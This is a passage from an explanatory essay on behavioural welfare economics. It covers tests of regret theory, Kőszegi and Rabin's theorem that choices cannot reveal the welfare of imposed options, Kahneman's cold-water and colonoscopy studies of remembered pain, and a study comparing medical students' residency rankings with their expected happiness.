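C was again straight, and exactly so for the median person, both for money that people might receive and for months of life. The shape of Q was much less clear, and Andersson and colleagues classified it in two ways. When they compared the whole curve with a straight line, Q curved upwards for 181 people and downwards for 131. When they compared the slopes of its segments, Q curved upwards for 51 people and downwards for 84, and they could not classify the other 177. They had also included a choice in which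 regret theory clearly favours one option, and 66 of the 312 people picked the other. Only 138 people (44%) both chose the option regret theory favours and had an upward-curving Q by the whole-curve comparison. By the slope comparison, even with a lenient cut-off, only 67 people (21.5%) did both.

Andersson and colleagues conclude that regret theory does not describe most people's choices. Noise may explain part of this result, because a few careless answers can make a person's Q curve in either direction. In Barcelona, too, the upward curve was statistically significant for only 10 of 42 students in one set of questions and 19 of 46 in the other. But noise would not explain why Q curved downwards more often than upwards when the researchers compared slopes. Andersson and colleagues also found that no participant characteristic they recorded, such as age or income, predicted the shape of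 Q. They suspect that Q may not measure anything meaningful about people's preferences.

A defender of regret theory could point out that neither experiment told people what the gamble they turned down would have paid, so they may have had little regret to avoid. Other experiments give this defence only weak support. Somasundaram and Diecidue (2017), in *Regret theory and risk attitudes*, found that upward-curving Q was predominant and that feedback about the rejected option changed people's attitudes to risk and regret, but they did not find the risk attitudes that regret theory predicts. Andersson and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Moritz Loewenfeld and Jiakun Zheng, who asked people in China to choose between gambles that had the same prizes and probabilities but matched them up differently. Their participants learned what the rejected gamble would have paid. This feedback made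 no significant difference, and the results, if anything, suggested a Q that curves downwards.

The doubts about Q do little damage to the measurement of C, because equal steps require only that Q rises and is symmetric for gains and losses. It can curve upwards, curve downwards or be straight. The steps are also equal under prospect theory, where each indifference means that the weight on an odd number times the utility of the step equals the weight on an even number times the utility of the move from €13 to €17. The weights may differ from the true probabilities, but they are the same in every round, so every step has the same utility.

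The researcher can no longer be sure which kind of utility the steps are equal in. If regret theory is true, they are equal in choiceless utility. If prospect theory is true, they are equal in the utility that explains people's choices, and nothing in that theory connects this utility to outcomes that nobody chose. Bleichrodt and colleagues call the function simply a utility function because their method uses only choices, though they mention that Loomes and Sugden called it choiceless utility.

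### Comparing choices with judgments

If people can judge choiceless utility by introspection, as Loomes and Sugden thought, researchers can check the chain by asking them directly how much more one sum is worth to them than another. Abdellaoui and colleagues did this with 50 economics students at the École Normale Supérieure in Cachan, and dropped three whose answers were erratic.

The students first built a trade-off chain by choosing between gambles with a one-in-three chance of the larger prize, starting from 5,000 French francs (about $830). The average next step was 8,048 francs. The researchers then asked for judgments that involved no gambles. They looked for the sum that a student preferred to 8,048 francs exactly as strongly as the student preferred 8,048 to 5,000. They repeated the question from each new sum until they had six steps.

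| Step | Chain from gambles (francs) | Chain from judgments (francs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

The difference between the two chains was not statistically significant at any step. In both chains, the gaps between successive sums widen as the sums rise, so an extra franc is worth less to someone who is getting more francs.

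An experiment with so few students can easily miss a real difference. To show that theirs could detect one, Abdellaoui and colleagues asked 34 of the students which sure sum was as good as a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the top prize in their chain and a one-third chance of 5,000 francs. The average answer was 13,329 francs. Under expected utility theory, this sum should be two-thirds of the way up the utility scale, but in the chain from gambles the sum at that point is 18,023 francs. The difference was highly significant. It disappeared when the researchers assumed, as earlier studies had found, that people treat a two-thirds chance as if it were about 0.51. The chain from gambles needs no such correction, which is the main reason to trust it more than ordinary questions about sure sums.

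This is the best evidence that a chain of gambles can measure choiceless utility as Loomes and Sugden understood it, but there are several reasons not to treat the two measures as identical. The chain from judgments is higher at every step after the shared one, by 12% at the end. Some of that gap may be an artefact. Every judgment was a comparison with the step from 5,000 to 8,048 francs, so if a student had overstated that step, every later step in the chain from judgments would be too long, while later steps in the chain from gambles would return to the right length. The shared step also makes the two chains look more alike, because it guarantees that they agree at the start.

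Abdellaoui and colleagues could compare only averages, because individual answers were too noisy for a person-by-person analysis to give significant results. The averages might therefore hide large disagreements between some students' judgments and gambles if other students' disagreements ran in the opposite direction. The money was also imaginary, because the researchers could not afford to pay out sums large enough for the curvature of utility to matter. They cite surveys that found little difference between real and imaginary stakes in simple choices, but those surveys did not compare choices with judgments.

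A deeper problem is that the two tasks may be the same task. In the gamble questions, a student weighs how much better 8,048 francs is than 5,000 against the difference in value between the gambles' other prizes. Abdellaoui and colleagues point out that this already appeals to a sense of how strongly one prefers one sum to another, so the agreement is unsurprising. It suggests that people consult the same sense of value in both tasks. The study did not test whether that sense accurately predicts how they would feel with the money, since no student in Cachan received 8,048 francs and reported on it afterwards.

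### What the chain cannot detect

Even if regret theory is true, the students answer carefully, and their sense of value is accurate, the chain gives C and the further questions give Q. Together they do not give R, the regret term, because Ruth and Leo have the same C and Q, yet having to choose takes 1.25 points from her and none from him. The method therefore measures the value of an assigned outcome but not how much choosing would change it.

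The formula also includes no effects of choosing other than regret and rejoicing. Suppose that Ana enjoys making her own decisions and gets the same small pleasure from any prize she has picked. This pleasure is on both sides of every comparison, so it cancels out just as Q does. Her chain correctly shows how much better €28.50 is than €20 when someone hands her the money, but it doesn't show that she would rather have picked the €20 than been handed it.

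The chain gives wrong values if the pleasure depends on the prize. Suppose Ana feels proud when a gamble she picked pays more than €40, and this pride is worth half a step. She gives the same answers as the average student, so the move from €36.60 to €44.50 looks as valuable as the move from €28.50 to €36.60. But half the value of the move to €44.50 is pride, which she wouldn't feel if a computer gave her the money. A planner who relied on her chain would then think the move did her twice as much good as it does.

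Extending the chain or changing the probabilities would not expose the mistake, because Ana would still answer exactly like someone who has no pride and whose C is a straight line. No other set of gambles would expose it either, since Kőszegi and Rabin proved that choices alone cannot rank situations imposed on people. To find out about her pride, a researcher would have to ask her how she feels, or give her the €44.50 without a choice and see what it is worth to her.

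## Cake and an unavoidable death: what choices cannot reveal

No set of gambles can expose Ana's pride because of a theorem that Kőszegi and Rabin published in 2008. They introduce it with a deliberately extreme example. A person can either eat cake or die early and painfully, and she always chooses the cake. It seems safe to conclude that she is better off with the cake available than with no way to avoid death. But suppose that her happiness depends on what she could have had as well as on what she gets:

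| Situation | Happiness |
|---|---|
| Death is the only option | 10 |
| Both are available and she chooses cake | 5 |
| Both are available and she chooses death | 0 |

When she can choose between cake and death, she compares 5 with 0 and takes the cake. The 10 for unavoidable death never affects what she does, because when death is the only option she has nothing to decide. Her choices therefore cannot reveal that she would be happiest if death were unavoidable.

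Kőszegi and Rabin do not think that anybody is like this. They advise using common sense and assuming that unavoidable death makes nobody happy. That assumption is sound, but it doesn't come from observing what people choose. They also give a more believable example of the same pattern. Someone might be happier if she had no way to learn when and how she will die, yet choose to find out if she could, because ignoring available information is unpleasant. An economist who saw her choose to find out would conclude that the information was good for her.

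### The theorem and its proof

Let U(X, x) be the utility a person gets from choosing x when X is the menu. A rational person picks the item with the highest U on whatever menu she faces. Now let W(X) be any function of the menu alone, so that it has the same value for every item on a given menu, and define a second utility function:

Ũ(X, x) = U(X, x) + W(X)

Someone with this second function who is deciding between x and y compares U(X, x) + W(X) with U(X, y) + W(X). W(X) is on both sides and cancels, so she makes the same choice from every menu as someone with the first function.

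In the cake example, let W be −20 for the menu with only death and 0 for the menu with both cake and death. The happiness of unavoidable death falls from 10 to −10, and the other two numbers stay the same. These numbers describe an ordinary person who dreads death, and she makes the same choices as the strange person in the table.

Kőszegi and Rabin's theorem generalises this. Take any collection of menus, a record of what somebody chose from each, and any one menu Z in the collection. There is always a way to assign happiness that makes every recorded choice the best one available and also makes Z the menu that leaves the person happiest. The proof takes three steps:

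1. On every menu, assign 1 to the item the person chose and 0 to all the others. Each recorded choice is now the best available.
2. Add 1 to every item on Z. The order of the items on Z does not change, so the choices still fit.
3. The person now gets 2 from facing Z and 1 from facing any other menu.

Since Z could have been any menu, the record does not rule out any menu as the best one for her. Kőszegi and Rabin call the result trivial once stated.

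W can add 20 to everything on one menu and nothing to another, which changes how the menus compare. Adding 20 to everything on every menu would only move the arbitrary zero of the utility scale and leave all the differences the same. A planner needs to compare menus, since a ban, a tax or an assignment replaces one menu with another. The theorem therefore applies to any policy that changes people's options, even if it leaves them with plenty to choose from.

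If a person is rational and menu independence holds, meaning that an outcome is worth the same to her whatever else was on the menu, she will never pick x over y from one menu and y over x from another. Psychologists have found many such reversals, and each is evidence that at least one of the two assumptions is false. But the absence of reversals does not show that both are true. The person who does best with unavoidable death, though her choices don't reveal it, never reverses a choice, for example. Bernheim (2008) stresses in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that the problem remains even when choices satisfy all the standard axioms.

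### Norma chooses between menus

Letting people choose the menu itself, which economists call a meta-choice, does not reveal whether the person in the example would prefer to have death as her only option. Even if she would, choosing that menu means choosing death when she could have had cake, and that choice gives her a utility of 0. She therefore keeps both options and eats the cake.

Bernheim and colleagues tell a less morbid version, based on Kőszegi and Rabin's remarks about guilt. Norma resembles the woman who shares with a stranger to avoid guilt. She always splits a sum of money equally with a friend, but she is selfish at heart, and she fervently wishes that somebody would take the decision away from her and give her all of it. Compare her with Clara, who simply likes her friend to have half:

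| | Norma | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody else splits the money equally | 5 | 5 |
| She splits it equally herself | 5 | 5 |
| Somebody else gives her all of it | 10 | 2 |
| She keeps all of it | 10 − 8 = 2 | 2 |

Norma loses 8 points to guilt if she keeps everything, so both women share, and a planner cannot tell them apart from their choices. If he has to divide the money for them, he should split it equally in Clara's case and give Norma all of it in hers.

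Suppose each woman can hand the decision to a third party who is certain to give her everything. Norma would get 10 if the third party acted without her, but if she asks him to act, she is still the reason her friend gets nothing, and she ends up with 2. So she declines, as Clara does, and splits the money equally. If she agreed to let a coin decide, she would be responsible for that agreement.

Kőszegi and Rabin call preferences like Norma's procedure-independent. She cares about which outcomes she could have brought about and which one she did, but not about the sequence of steps in between. For such a person, a choice among several menus is equivalent to a single choice from all their items combined, so adding another layer of choice gives the economist no new information.

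The same difficulty affects any attempt to learn how much people value autonomy. Bernheim and colleagues point out that nobody can choose to have no autonomy. Someone who chooses to limit her later options is exercising autonomy, so her choice does not show how she would feel if the government had limited them for her.

Meta-choices can work for people whose feelings do depend on the procedure. In 2001 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published a theory of temptation that relies on such choices. In it, the woman who is happiest with an apple when there is no candy in sight would reveal this by choosing a menu with only an apple over a menu with an apple and candy. Many people do something similar when they decide not to buy sweets. Kőszegi and Rabin find the inference convincing when time separates the two decisions, since it is easier to give up candy in the shop than when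 it is in front of you.

However, the theory also assumes that a woman who keeps the candy on her menu is at least as well off as she would be without it. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine somebody who would enjoy life on a health farm, where nothing tempts her, but would feel humiliated by choosing to go there. She never signs up, though she would be better off if somebody sent her. Her choices look just like those of a person who isn't tempted by candy and simply prefers it to apples.

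### Menus of menus

Norma feels as guilty about asking someone else to give her the money as about keeping it. Many people would probably feel less guilty the further they were from the final act. Bernheim and colleagues therefore ask whether meta-choices could reveal what is good for people whose feelings change from one stage of a decision to the next.

They describe a decision as a series of menus. A diner chooses a cuisine, then a restaurant and then a dish. The dishes at one restaurant form a level-1 menu, the restaurants that serve one cuisine form a level-2 menu, and the cuisines form a level-3 menu. If M₁ is the level-1 menu, M₂ the level-2 menu and so on up to level J, a person who ends up with x gets

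V = u(x) + π₁(x, M₁) + π₂(M₁, M₂) + … + π_J(M_{J−1}, M_J)

Here u(x) is the value of x itself, and each π is the pleasure or discomfort of choosing at that level. Bernheim and colleagues require π to be zero whenever a menu has only one item, because then there is no choice to have feelings about. So u(x) is the value the person gets if a planner assigns x, which regret theorists call choiceless utility.

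Proposition 1 shows that the requirement about one-item menus does not solve the problem, even though it forbids adding an arbitrary W to an assigned outcome. Even with data on every choice from level 1 to level J, the same choices are compatible with any function u.

To see why, take a diner with the utility function above and replace u with any other function ũ. Then change her feelings about choosing a dish to make up the difference:

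π̃₁(x, M₁) = π₁(x, M₁) + u(x) − ũ(x) + f₁(M₁)

Adding ũ(x) gives the previous total plus f₁(M₁). Since f₁ depends only on the menu, the diner still chooses the same dish. We include f₁ so that her feelings are zero when the menu contains only one dish x, which is true if f₁({x}) = ũ(x) − u(x).

So far f₁ has had no effect, but it would change her choice between restaurants. To prevent this, subtract it from her feelings at the next level:

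π̃₂(M₁, M₂) = π₂(M₁, M₂) − f₁(M₁) + f₂(M₂)

Now f₁ cancels, leaving f₂, which depends only on the list of restaurants she was given. f₂ has to equal f₁(M₁) when M₁ is the only restaurant on the list, so that her feelings are again zero when there is nothing to choose. The same step works at every higher level. At the top level, the only remaining term depends on a menu she did not choose, so it affects none of her choices.

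Suppose Norma loses 8 points through guilt if she keeps the money herself but only 2 if she asks the third party to give it to her. She will ask him, because she then gets 10 − 2 = 8 points instead of the 5 she would get by sharing. An economist who assumes that only the last stage of a decision causes any feelings would conclude, correctly in her case, that Norma would like a planner to give her everything.

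Dora makes the same choices for a different reason. If somebody else decides, she gets 5 from an equal split and 2 from having all the money. But the relief of handing the decision over is worth 6 points to her, so asking the third party gives her 2 + 6 = 8. The economist would reach the same conclusion about Dora, and a planner who acted on it would leave her with 2 when she could have had 5.

Economists often rely on this kind of inference. Suppose a woman would earn $3 for certain by performing a decision task, but is just as happy to skip it for $2. Economists may infer that avoiding the discomfort of the task is worth $1 to her. This inference is right only if turning down the task causes no feelings of its own, and Bernheim and colleagues prove that choices cannot test that assumption. Choices between menus cannot show whether choosing between menus is itself pleasant or unpleasant.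 An economist could study choices between collections of menus, but would then need the same assumption about those choices.

They allow that choices at a sufficiently high level would reveal u if feelings about choosing fade away at that level. But the economist would need to know why those feelings faded. If Norma felt no guilt only because she had lost track of where a long series of decisions was leading, her choice would not be a reliable guide to what she wants.

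### Envy that nobody acts on

Guilt can also prevent people from acting on envy. In experiments with anonymous partners who have done them no harm, most people choose $11 for themselves and $25 for the other person over $10 each. They may dislike coming out behind but feel too guilty to reduce the other person's payment to avoid it.

Suppose that Eve gets a point for every dollar she receives and loses half a point for every dollar by which the other person is ahead of her. If a computer gives her $11 and the other person $25, she gets 11 − 7 = 4. If it gives them $10 each, she gets 10. But when she makes the choice herself, she also feels guilty about destroying money, and loses a point for each dollar by which the total falls short of the larger total available. The totals are $36 and $20, so choosing ($10, $10) would give her 10 − 16 = −6, while ($11, $25) still gives her 4. She chooses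 ($11, $25), although she would get 6 more points if somebody imposed the equal split.

Eve's guilt determines what she does, and yet she never feels any, because she always chooses the option that avoids it. Kőszegi and Rabin use a general formula of this kind to show how far choice and well-being can come apart. One function, g, ranks the outcomes by how virtuous it is to choose them, and another, f, measures how much the person likes them:

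h = f(outcome) − θ × (highest g on the menu − g of the outcome)

If θ is large enough, the person always does the most virtuous thing, so g alone determines her choices. The term in brackets is then always zero, so f alone determines how well off she is. An economist can learn a lot about g from her choices but nothing about f.

There is some evidence that envy like Eve's exists. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a 1989 survey by George Loewenstein and colleagues, who asked people how satisfied they would be with different settlements of various disputes. People said they would be less satisfied when the other party got more and their own share stayed the same. Erzo Luttmer and others have found that people tend to be less satisfied with life when their neighbours are richer. Rabin had earlier published the results on choices with Gary Charness, and their paper implicitly treated choices as more reliable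 than the survey answers. Kőszegi and Rabin now say this was unwarranted, since people may dislike being behind and still refuse to hurt anyone to prevent it. But none of this evidence shows that most people who choose ($11, $25) would be happier if somebody imposed ($10, $10), because the settlements were imaginary and neighbours compare themselves over many years and in many ways.

Revenge raises a similar question. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Many people reject $2 out of $10, evidently to punish the proposer for being unfair. They may enjoy the revenge, or the insult may make them miserable whatever they do. A planner can't tell from their refusal whether they would be better off without the right to refuse.

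Economists have also used sharing experiments to estimate how much redistribution people want from governments, and Bernheim and colleagues object to this for the same reason.

### Are "chosen" and "assigned" different outcomes?

A defender of the standard theory could reply that Norma does not violate it, because she gets different amounts of utility from two different things, having all the money because she took it and having it because somebody gave it to her. Sen describes people in this way. He distinguishes a culmination outcome, which is only what a person ends up with, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes how it came about. A guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but she may not want to rush to it herself. Her behaviour looks inconsistent if we describe only where she ends up sitting, but once we include how she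 came to sit there, she has an orderly ranking: the best chair when the host assigns it, then an ordinary chair that she picks, then the best chair when she grabs it.

Comprehensive outcomes make the choices of Norma, Eve and the person with the cake consistent, but they don't help an economist discover the ranking. The guest can choose between an ordinary chair and grabbing the best one, so her behaviour reveals which of those she prefers. She can never choose "the best chair, assigned by the host", because the chair would then be chosen rather than assigned. She could ask the host to lead her to it, but "the best chair, because I asked for it" is a different outcome, which she may like no better than grabbing the chair.

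This is a more serious obstacle than the one Sugden found with Ruth's tickets. Nobody can offer Ruth a choice between certain pairs of outcomes, but each of those outcomes is something she could choose. An outcome that by definition nobody chose cannot be an option in any experiment.

So "Norma would prefer to be given everything" must be about how she would feel or what she wishes for, not what she would choose. Those who think economists should discuss only choices will see this as a reason to stop asking whether she would prefer this.

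### Whether economists need to know

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defend that position in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, which criticizes the growing use of psychology and brain research in economics. According to the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), they did not mind economists taking ideas for models from psychology, but they objected to using psychological findings to support or reject economic models or to set new standards of welfare such as happiness. They argue that economic data can at best reveal what a person wants or has chosen in a particular situation. On this view, saying that a policy makes someone better off just means that she would choose it. They defend the same view of welfare in *Welfare without Happiness* (2007).

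Someone who uses "welfare" only to mean what people choose avoids the theorem, because they infer nothing further from those choices. But a planner who uses this definition has no guidance on how to divide the money for Norma. She has never chosen between being given half and being given everything, and could not. An economist who advises him to split the money equally, because Norma always does, assumes that she feels the same about his decisions as about her own. Bernheim notes that this assumption rules out the possibility that she benefits from not being responsible for the decision.

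Bernheim's 2008 proposal, developed with Antonio Rangel, also defines welfare in terms of choice. Bernheim gave three possible reasons for deferring to choices. They may be good proxies for well-being, deference may lead to better government, or choice may deserve respect for its own sake. The theorem undermines the first reason unless economists add an assumption that choices cannot test, but it does not affect the other two. Someone who distrusts officials' claims to know that citizens secretly want the opposite of what they choose can still tell the planner to copy Norma's choice, and accept that she may be less happy as a result.

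Critics reply that economists already go beyond choices. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure can reveal. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, add that economists teach millions of students when interfering with free exchange makes people worse off. They think it would be odd to keep teaching this but rule out questions about well-being once the evidence comes from psychology. If "worse off" means only that people did not get what they would have chosen, the lesson is true but much weaker than most students will think.

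Kőszegi and Rabin think economists should keep inferring welfare from choices. They call this the best scientific approach to well-being yet formulated, and they think menu independence is often a good enough assumption. They describe many of their own examples as boundary cases, meant to show that every welfare conclusion in economics depends on assumptions about what makes people happy. They argue that economists should choose those assumptions openly and check them against other evidence, including people's reports of how happy they are.

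The theorem alone gives little reason to doubt any particular conclusion, because W can be any function, and most possible functions are as far-fetched as happiness at an unavoidable death. A critic also needs a believable account of why feelings about choosing would matter in the case at hand, as guilt does when people share money. Judging whether it is believable takes some knowledge of people's feelings, the kind of evidence Gul and Pesendorfer wanted to keep out of welfare economics.

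## Cold water and hospital residencies: experienced utility against decision utility

Kőszegi and Rabin wanted economists to check their assumptions about welfare against people's reports of how they feel. In two well-known studies, people's reports disagree with their choices. Students who had put their hands in cold water mostly chose to repeat the more painful trial. Future doctors' rankings of hospital residencies did not match how happy they expected to be at each one. The students' choice looks like a mistake, but the doctors may have cared about other things besides happiness.

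### Ninety seconds of cold water

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, told 32 male students at the University of California that they would put a hand in cold water three times. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to about 15°C. The warmer water was still painful, but most students found it noticeably less so. Some students had the short trial first and others the long one.

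The students used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the average reading was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, so the first minute felt much the same in both. During the extra half-minute the average fell by 2.65 points.

The experimenter then asked each student which trial he would repeat as his third, and 22 of the 32 (69%) picked the long one. The long trial was the short one with another half-minute of pain added, so a student who wanted as little pain as possible would have picked the short one. Of the 21 students whose discomfort had clearly fallen at the end, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the 11 who had noticed little or no improvement.

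On average, the students rated the long trial as less uncomfortable overall and easier to cope with. Most knew it had lasted longer, but this hardly affected their choices. One student, after comparing the two durations, muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

The dial might have drawn attention to the worst and last moments, so the team repeated the experiment without it. This time 24 of 37 people chose the long trial. An even split in preferences could produce that result by chance, but it would be unlikely to produce the combined result of the two experiments, 46 of 69. Schreiber and Kahneman later found the same pattern with unpleasant noises. People preferred to repeat ten seconds of a loud noise followed by four seconds of a quieter one, rather than the ten loud seconds alone, and they did not learn to avoid the longer noise over ten decisions.

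Members of the original team ran all these experiments. The evidence on how people rate past experiences, as opposed to which ones they choose to repeat, is much broader. In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) pooled 174 results and found that ratings depended strongly on the most intense moment and the last one (a correlation of 0.58) and hardly at all on how long the experience lasted.

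### Moments, memories and totals

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues divide experienced utility into several kinds. Instant utility is how good or bad a single moment feels, which is what the dial recorded. Remembered utility is how good or bad a person later judges the whole experience to have been. Total utility is how good or bad the whole experience was, counting every moment.

Remembered utility roughly follows the peak-end rule, by which people judge an experience by the average of its most intense moment and its last one. They also tend to disregard how long it lasted, which is called duration neglect. In a Toronto hospital, colonoscopies took from 4 to 69 minutes. Patients' ratings of the whole procedure correlated 0.67 with the average of the worst and last moments, and only 0.03 with its length.

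Suppose that a student's discomfort is 8 throughout the first minute of either trial, and that it then falls steadily from 8 to 4 in the extra half-minute:

| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total discomfort (points × seconds) | 8 × 60 = 480 | 480 + 6 × 30 = 660 |
| Average of the worst and last moments | (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 | (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 |

The student suffers more in the long trial but remembers it as milder, and he chooses by what he remembers.

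Alaybek and colleagues found that the average of all the moments in an experience predicts people's ratings about as well as the peak-end rule does. In the table, that average is 8 for the short trial and 660 / 90 = 7.3 for the long one, so a student who remembered the average would also pick the long trial. His mistake comes from ignoring duration, whether or not people give special weight to endings.

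### Why the long trial is worse

Adding up discomfort second by second may look like an arbitrary way to decide which trial was worse. Kahneman and colleagues derive it from three conditions on total utility:

1. Adding a neutral period, one that feels neither good nor bad, leaves the total unchanged.
2. Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total utility raises the total for the whole.

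The first two conditions imply that the long trial cannot be better than the short one. By condition 1, adding 30 neutral seconds to the end of the short trial leaves its total unchanged. Making those seconds painful turns it into the long trial and, by condition 2, cannot raise the total. If half a minute of pain is worse than a neutral half-minute, condition 3 implies that the long trial is strictly worse.

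Kahneman and colleagues prove that the three conditions hold if and only if total utility ranks experiences by

∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never falls as u rises and is zero at the neutral point. The function v is there because a scale may be uneven. Going from 2 to 3 on the dial may be a smaller change in discomfort than going from 7 to 8. If the steps on the scale are equal, v is unnecessary and total utility is simply the area under the curve, as in the table. But the long trial comes out worse whichever v is correct, since every extra second was unpleasant.

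Condition 3 implies that the value of one part of an experience does not depend on the others. That sounds false, since a strenuous walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the walk will then feel worse while it is happening, so the instant utilities already include the effect of the tennis. This demands a lot of the measurements. *Back to Kahneman*, a 2024 article, argues that the theory needs reports that capture every relevant aspect of how a moment feels, and experiences that are fully independent of any others they might be combined with. Perhaps few experiences meet both conditions, though a minute in cold water probably comes closer than a year in a hospital job.

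If instant utility must include everything that affects how a moment feels, it must include feelings about having chosen. A bettor who broods over a lost bet has lower instant utility while he broods. So in principle a dial could measure choiceless utility for people who were assigned an experience, and the utility of the chosen option for people who picked it.

In the cold-water experiment, the experimenter assigned the first two trials, and the students did not know beforehand that one would be longer, so the readings estimate the choiceless utility of each. After the students had chosen a third trial, the experimenter told them that it would not take place, so no student experienced a trial he had picked. The experiment therefore compares what the students felt with what they later chose, but it does not show whether choosing the cold water would have made it easier or harder to bear.

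### Whether the students made a mistake

Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the long trial a mistake. In interviews, the students did not mention any advantage that would have made the extra pain worthwhile. They all took their hands out as soon as they could, and the relief was greater after the short trial. The team also doubted that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would keep his hand in the water for another 30. In unpublished experiments, people choosing between written records of a long and a short trial almost always chose the short one.

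A defender of the students could say that memories matter too. If an unpleasant memory troubles someone for years, a milder ending may be worth some extra pain. The theory allows for this, because a single outcome can include separate periods, such as a safari and the evenings of slide shows that follow it. Memories of a cold hand are probably too trivial to justify the extra pain, but memories of a medical procedure may not be.

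In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination for a randomly selected half, without telling them. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients less painful than what came before. The patients who had the extra minute remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant and were more likely to come back for another, which could save some of their lives.

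Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, argues that in ordinary practice doctors should not prolong a procedure to improve the patient's memory of it without the patient's knowledge. Most patients would care about extra pain that has no immediate medical benefit, so they can't make an informed decision if they aren't told about it. But telling them might spoil the effect, and nobody has tested whether it would.

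Kahneman and colleagues had noticed that patients who only read a description of the longer procedure would probably refuse it, while patients who had been through both versions would generally prefer to repeat the longer one. Choices based on experience usually carry more authority than choices based on a description, but here the experienced patients are relying on a faulty summary of their experience. An economist who infers welfare only from choices has no way to decide which of these conflicting choices counts.

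It is hard to measure the value of a memory by asking people how much it matters to them. The experiments in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* (2025) include a choice between ten hours of pain that a person will never recall and one hour of pain that they will soon recall. Someone might find painful memories very unpleasant and still want to keep their memory intact, and a single choice between these options would not separate the two motives.

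### Future doctors and the jobs they rank

The students in the cold-water experiment chose quickly, relying on a misleading memory. In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014) studied a decision that people take months to make. American medical students apply in their final year for a residency, a hospital training job that lasts three to seven years. After their interviews they submit a ranking of the programmes, the programmes rank the applicants, and a national algorithm matches the two sides. The algorithm was designed to make honest ranking the best strategy for students.

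The economists wanted to know whether surveys of well-being can stand in for choices when there are no choices to observe. Clean air isn't sold directly, for instance, so an economist may estimate how much happier cleaner air and more money each make people. The ratio between the two gives a price for clean air, but that price reflects what people want only if they would make the same trade-off when choosing.

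The economists approached 122 medical schools, and 23 agreed to take part. The survey opened at the deadline for submitting rankings and closed before students learned their placements. About 18% of students at the participating schools completed it. The economists analysed the answers of 561 students, half of whom had submitted their rankings within the previous 11 days.

Each student listed their top four programmes. For each one, they rated from 1 to 100 how happy they would feel on a typical day there, how satisfied they would be with their life as a whole, and where the programme would put them on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. They also rated nine features of the programme, such as its prestige, its location, and how desirable it was for their partner.

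The economists assumed that students rank programmes by a score:

score = β₁ × prestige + β₂ × social life + … + error

They estimated the weights (the βs) that best explained the rankings students had submitted. They then did the same for the rankings of programmes implied by each student's answers about happiness, life satisfaction and the ladder, taking each measure separately. If a survey question captured everything students cared about, it would produce the same weights as their choices.

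The table gives the weights on six of the features. A weight of 1 is the average size of the nine weights in that column.

| Feature | Submitted ranking | Happiness | Life satisfaction | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Future career prospects | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Desirability for partner | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Location | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
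| Social life | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Life seeming worthwhile | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

In their submitted rankings, students treated a point of prestige as worth about 1.6 points of social life. Judged by the ladder, it was worth about 0.3 points, and judged by daily happiness it was worth nothing. The estimates imply that if two programmes differed only by 20 points of prestige, a student would rank the more prestigious one higher 62% of the time but would expect to be happier there only 50% of the time.

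The ladder question came closest to the students' choices, but its weight for the typical feature was still off by 63%, compared with 99% for the happiness question. Combining the three questions in the proportions that best predicted the rankings reduced the error only to 58%.

One possible explanation is that students were giving up happiness during the residency for a better life afterwards. Benjamin and colleagues therefore also asked how happy students expected to be in the first ten years of their career, in the rest of it, and after retirement. Adding these answers to the calculation made little difference, and the error was still 87%.

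The true gap is probably larger than the measured one. Students rated the programmes soon after ranking them, and some may have adjusted their ratings to justify the ranking, or let their general enthusiasm for a programme raise all of its scores. Either would make the ratings match the choices more closely than they should. The students who answered may not be typical of all medical students, but the gap appeared among men and women, single and married students, and students with high and low test scores.

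### Same winner, different trade-offs

Despite the different weights, students often gave the programme they preferred a higher survey rating. When a student ranked one programme above another, the ladder rating was higher for the preferred programme in 65% of cases, the same in 18% and lower in 17%. Excluding ties, it was higher for the preferred programme in 80% of cases.

These findings are compatible because weights do not matter when one option is better on every feature. If a hospital has more prestige and a better social life than its rival, any positive weights will favour it. In 16% of the pairs, one programme was at least as good as the other on all nine features, and many other pairs came close. The weights decide the result only when a person has to give up one good thing for another, which is also when a government most needs guidance. A higher cigarette tax, for example, leaves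 smokers with less money but may improve their health.

In a 2012 survey, the same four economists had asked about 13 imaginary decisions in which every option sacrificed something. People's choices still matched the option they expected to bring more well-being 83% of the time, though the figure varied widely between decisions. The match also held when half the participants answered only about choices and the other half only about well-being, so it was not just an effect of asking both questions together. Expected well-being explained almost all of the choice between an apple and an orange, but in the kind of important decision that students typically face, other features of the options influenced choices even after the economists allowed for expected well-being.

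### Mistakes or other goals?

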